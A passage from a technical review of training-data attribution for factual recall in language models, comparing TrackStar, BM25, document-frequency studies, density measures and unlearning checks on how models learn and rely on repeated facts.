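The available evidence for saturation is mixed. TrackStar's reciprocal rank on the T-REx sentences was 0.358 for facts the model got right and 0.379 for facts it got wrong, while BM25 scored about 0.59 on both. The difference is in the expected direction, but it should have been much larger if saturation were strong for every known fact. A model can answer correctly while giving the answer a probability of only 0.4, so the facts it got right include many that are not saturated, and the effect may be larger among the most frequent ones.

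Chang and colleagues also tried log-odds gradients, which scored 0.293 against 0.295 for ordinary loss gradients. They multiplied each token's log-odds gradient by its confidence factor, which turns it back into the loss gradient, so the similar scores don't show that saturation is unimportant. Yu and colleagues got their improvement by leaving the factor out.

Dilution could be a third cause of the fall. TrackStar's curvature matrix shrinks directions that many training documents share, and thousands of statements of the same fact would share such a direction. The matrix raised the average reciprocal rank on C4 from 0.252 to 0.338, but that average covers all six frequency groups. Breaking down the gradient cosine results by frequency would show whether the matrix hurts results on the most repeated facts. Running BM25 on the same groups would help separate odd queries from the two causes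 inside the model, since BM25 doesn't use the model.

### Passages that reinforce a common answer

Sixty-two percent of TrackStar's top-ranked passages contained at least part of the answer's name. Many of these passages don't state the fact and may only make the answer more likely in general, for example by making "English" a more likely answer to questions about a language.

Names can work the same way. The model correctly named Addis Ababa as the city where Alemayehu Shumye died. The top passage was a biography of a professor named Alemayehu who writes about Ethiopian politics, and the second was a reader's comment on a song by Alemayehu Eshete with Addis Ababa in its title. Neither mentions Shumye. The model may have guessed the city from the first name. If so, these passages are reasonable sources for the answer, although a list of supporting documents would not include them.

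Other passages teach the model the pattern of the question. For the prompt "Disneyland is named after", the top result described Gerlaw City and the settler Robert Gerlaw. This passage resembles the documents in the mT5 removal experiments that taught a type of answer instead of a particular fact.

Some results look like noise. For the city where Cadillac was formed, the top passage was an advertisement for a comedy podcast. Chang and colleagues suspect that long or repetitive passages can score high by accumulating many weakly relevant tokens, especially when saturation lowers the scores of better passages.

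*Under the Influence* gives a second count, for a small model trained on 4.8 billion tokens of Wikipedia. Using K-FAC, a simpler version of EK-FAC, the researchers found that 66% of the ten most influential sentences named only one of the fact's entities and 19% named both. They also found sentences that gave the relation without the right answer, such as a statement about the capital of a different country. Because two methods agreed on two corpora, TrackStar's single-entity passages are less likely to all be errors, though gradient methods share some weaknesses and this could be one of them.

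These passages are also redundant, perhaps far more so than statements of the fact. Suppose each text that mentions English slightly strengthens the answer "English". Millions of web pages mention English, so deleting the ten that rank highest would hardly affect the model's answer, even if all ten contributed to it.

Chang and colleagues also traced the 1,592 answers that the model got wrong. For 28.5% of them, at least one of the top ten passages supported the model's answer. Many of these answers were right. For example, the model called Ricky Gervais an actor where the dataset has comedian, and it placed Victoria Park in the United Kingdom where the dataset has Australia. A question about a natural fact may have several true answers, each with its own supporting documents. Researchers can avoid this problem by inventing the facts.

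### Document counts and what a model knows

*Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* tested whether the number of documents about a fact predicts whether a model knows it, without using attribution scores. The study searched 2.1 terabytes of pretraining text for the people, places and things named in trivia questions, which took about three weeks on a machine with 128 processor cores. It then compared the document counts with the accuracy of models trained on those texts.

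The open model BLOOM-176B answered 25% of TriviaQA questions correctly when about 10 documents mentioned both the question's entity and the answer, and more than 55% when about 10,000 did, a gain of roughly 10 percentage points for each tenfold increase. If the same slope held when documents about one fact were deleted, deleting half of them would lower the chance of a right answer by about 3 points, and deleting 90% would lower it by about 10. But the slope comes from comparing different questions, so it may not describe what happens to a single question.

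To check whether questions about obscure facts are simply harder, the researchers tested people who had the relevant Wikipedia text. These people were most accurate on the questions with the fewest documents. The researchers also tried counting only the documents that name the question's entity, or only those that name the answer. Neither count predicted the model's accuracy on questions whose two entities appeared together fewer than five times.

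*Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared document counts with recall for 1,197 facts in 12 languages, using OLMo-7B and its training corpus, Dolma. After 1.7 trillion tokens of training, the correlation between the logarithm of a fact's frequency and the model's probability of recalling it was 0.93. This figure presumably comes from groups of facts with similar frequencies, since a model either recalls a single fact or doesn't. Predictions for individual facts are much less certain.

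Liu and colleagues tested this by choosing, for each language, the cut-off that best separated recalled facts from the rest. The English cut-off, 108 documents, classified 82% of the facts correctly. But the model recalled about 80% of the English facts, so predicting "recalled" every time would be nearly as accurate. The best cut-offs ranged from 12 documents for Spanish to 3,485 for Arabic, so 108 is not a general threshold for learning a fact.

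In Catalan, the model recalled 384 facts even though they fell below the cut-off. Liu and colleagues found that recall of these facts depends mostly on frequent English versions of them, with names that look alike in both languages. These exceptions are more informative for attribution, because a researcher who deleted every Catalan source would leave the English ones in place. The documents that support a natural fact can therefore be in a language the researcher did not search.

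How a document refers to an entity also matters. *LMEnt* (2025) trained models on text in which entity mentions, including indirect ones, had been tracked. A 1-billion-parameter model answered more accurately when a fact's two entities appeared together in the training text under their explicit names. Counting documents by name may therefore miss fewer useful ones than the number of skipped pronouns would suggest.

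### Density instead of a list of sources

Attribution methods usually assume that a small set of training documents is responsible for each output. For a fact with thousands of sources, this assumption may be wrong. Kirchenbauer, Honke and colleagues (2024), in *LMD3*, dropped it and measured how crowded the training data is around a query. They used a separate model to turn every text into a vector and computed

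$$\text{density}(q) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} K(x_i, q)$$

where q is the query's vector, the x_i are the vectors of the n training texts, and K is a function that is large for nearby vectors and close to zero for distant ones. If m near-copies of a statement lie close to the query, each adds about the same amount, so the density rises in proportion to m. No text loses credit because others say the same thing, unlike in TRAK or the Shapley value.

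Kirchenbauer and colleagues first tested this by leaking 1,000 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models, into a fine-tuning set. They included exact copies and up to three paraphrases of each question, then trained Llama 2 7B on the set for two epochs. More copies and closer paraphrases raised both the density around a question and the model's accuracy on it. The researchers combined redundancy and exposure into "effective epochs", which weights each reading of a paraphrase by its similarity to the original question.

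The effect was weaker in a pretraining corpus. For the language model Pythia 6.9B, they divided the training data into 3.5 billion short segments and estimated the density around each query from its 1,000 nearest neighbours and 10,000 random segments. As expected, the model predicted training text better where the nearest neighbours were closer. With only the random segments, the relation was noisy and slightly reversed. They suggest that a text fairly close to the whole corpus on average may have no especially close neighbours.

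The neighbours have almost no effect on the full density formula at this scale, because they make up 1,000 of 3.5 billion segments and the random sample represents all the others. Researchers studying a repeated fact therefore have to examine the local part separately. For MMLU questions, which did not come from the training data, denser neighbourhoods were associated with slightly better predictions of the correct answers, but density was not reliably related to how well the model predicted the questions themselves.

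Density is suitable for testing whether the corpus covers a topic well, and the only thing it requires from the language model is its performance. But it can't distinguish a statement of a fact from similar text. "Marie Curie was born in Paris" would probably lie close to the correct sentence, and a thousand copies of it would raise the density around a question about her birthplace while teaching the model the wrong answer. The method also doesn't identify which documents the model needed.

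### Attribution by corpus region, checked by unlearning

Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Capability Provenance in Language Models*, found attribution scores too noisy to interpret for individual documents, so they analyzed groups of documents instead. They sorted Dolma3, the pretraining corpus of the open model OLMo3-7B, into 576 bins, each combining one of 24 topics with one of 24 formats, such as "Literature" with "Customer Support". They used TrackStar to score a sample of 5.68 million documents against four benchmarks and averaged the scores in each bin.

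They then checked the averages by unlearning, which means further training that pushes a model to forget chosen documents. For each topic, they compared the damage from forgetting documents in high-influence bins with the damage from forgetting random documents from the same topic. Each benchmark had 72 such comparisons, from 24 topics and three random seeds.

| Benchmark | Extra loss of accuracy from forgetting high-influence documents (median, percentage points) | 95% interval |
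|---|---|---|
| SocialIQA (reasoning about social situations) | +1.60 | +1.3 to +2.2 |
| MMLU, science and technical subjects | +0.20 | −0.03 to +0.55 |
| MMLU, social sciences | +0.17 | −0.18 to +0.42 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science questions) | −0.26 | −0.43 to −0.09 |

The rankings clearly passed the test only on SocialIQA. On the two MMLU benchmarks, the closest of the four to tests of factual knowledge, the extra damage was too small to distinguish from zero with much confidence. On ARC-Challenge, forgetting random documents did more harm.

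Grouping documents should help with redundancy, since a bin that held all of a fact's sources would get full credit for it. But the sources of a well-known fact are probably spread across many bins. The sample also covers less than half a percent of the 1.26 billion distinct documents in the corpus, so after unlearning, the model could still retain a fact from copies outside the sample. This might explain the weak results for knowledge, although Matlin and colleagues did not test single facts. They state that their check does not identify individual documents that caused a behaviour.

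Unlearning also differs from training without the documents. It damages a trained model, and the damage can spread to other abilities, which is why the random controls matter. A model that never saw the documents could have learned the same things from other text.

### What observation leaves open

If TrackStar's top ten for a fact contains four passages that state it, the model may have needed those four, or it may have learned the fact from a hundred others and would give the same answer without them. The ranking would look the same in both cases. The correlation between document counts and accuracy also doesn't show whether the counted documents caused the accuracy, because a frequently mentioned fact tends to have more indirect mentions, more translations and more pages about each entity alone.

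Experiments that change the training data suggest that these other documents matter. When Nadkarni and colleagues replaced every document that mentions both of a fact's entities in one stretch of OLMo 2's pretraining, accuracy on the affected facts dropped but stayed 31 to 67 percentage points above the accuracy of always giving the most common answer. To suppress learning completely, they had to replace every document that mentions either entity, which made up 17% to 44% of the data in that stretch.

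*Under the Influence* compares a Wikipedia model with a second one trained without the sentences that name both entities of a fact, or that name one of them if that entity was fairly rare. On 3,221 facts with at least ten co-occurrences, accuracy fell only from 20.5% to 17.3%, a net loss of about 100 facts. The second model failed on 261 facts that the first had learned, so it must have gained roughly 160 that the first had missed.

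The researchers think such gains occur because competing answers were removed. For example, a model that has lost the sentences linking Warsaw to Poland may stop giving Warsaw as the capital of the Czech Republic. Chance differences between training runs could also explain the gains, since the researchers trained each model with a single seed and shuffled the data differently. Some of the 261 lost facts may then have disappeared for reasons unrelated to the deleted sentences, and those facts would have no correct sources for an attribution method to find.
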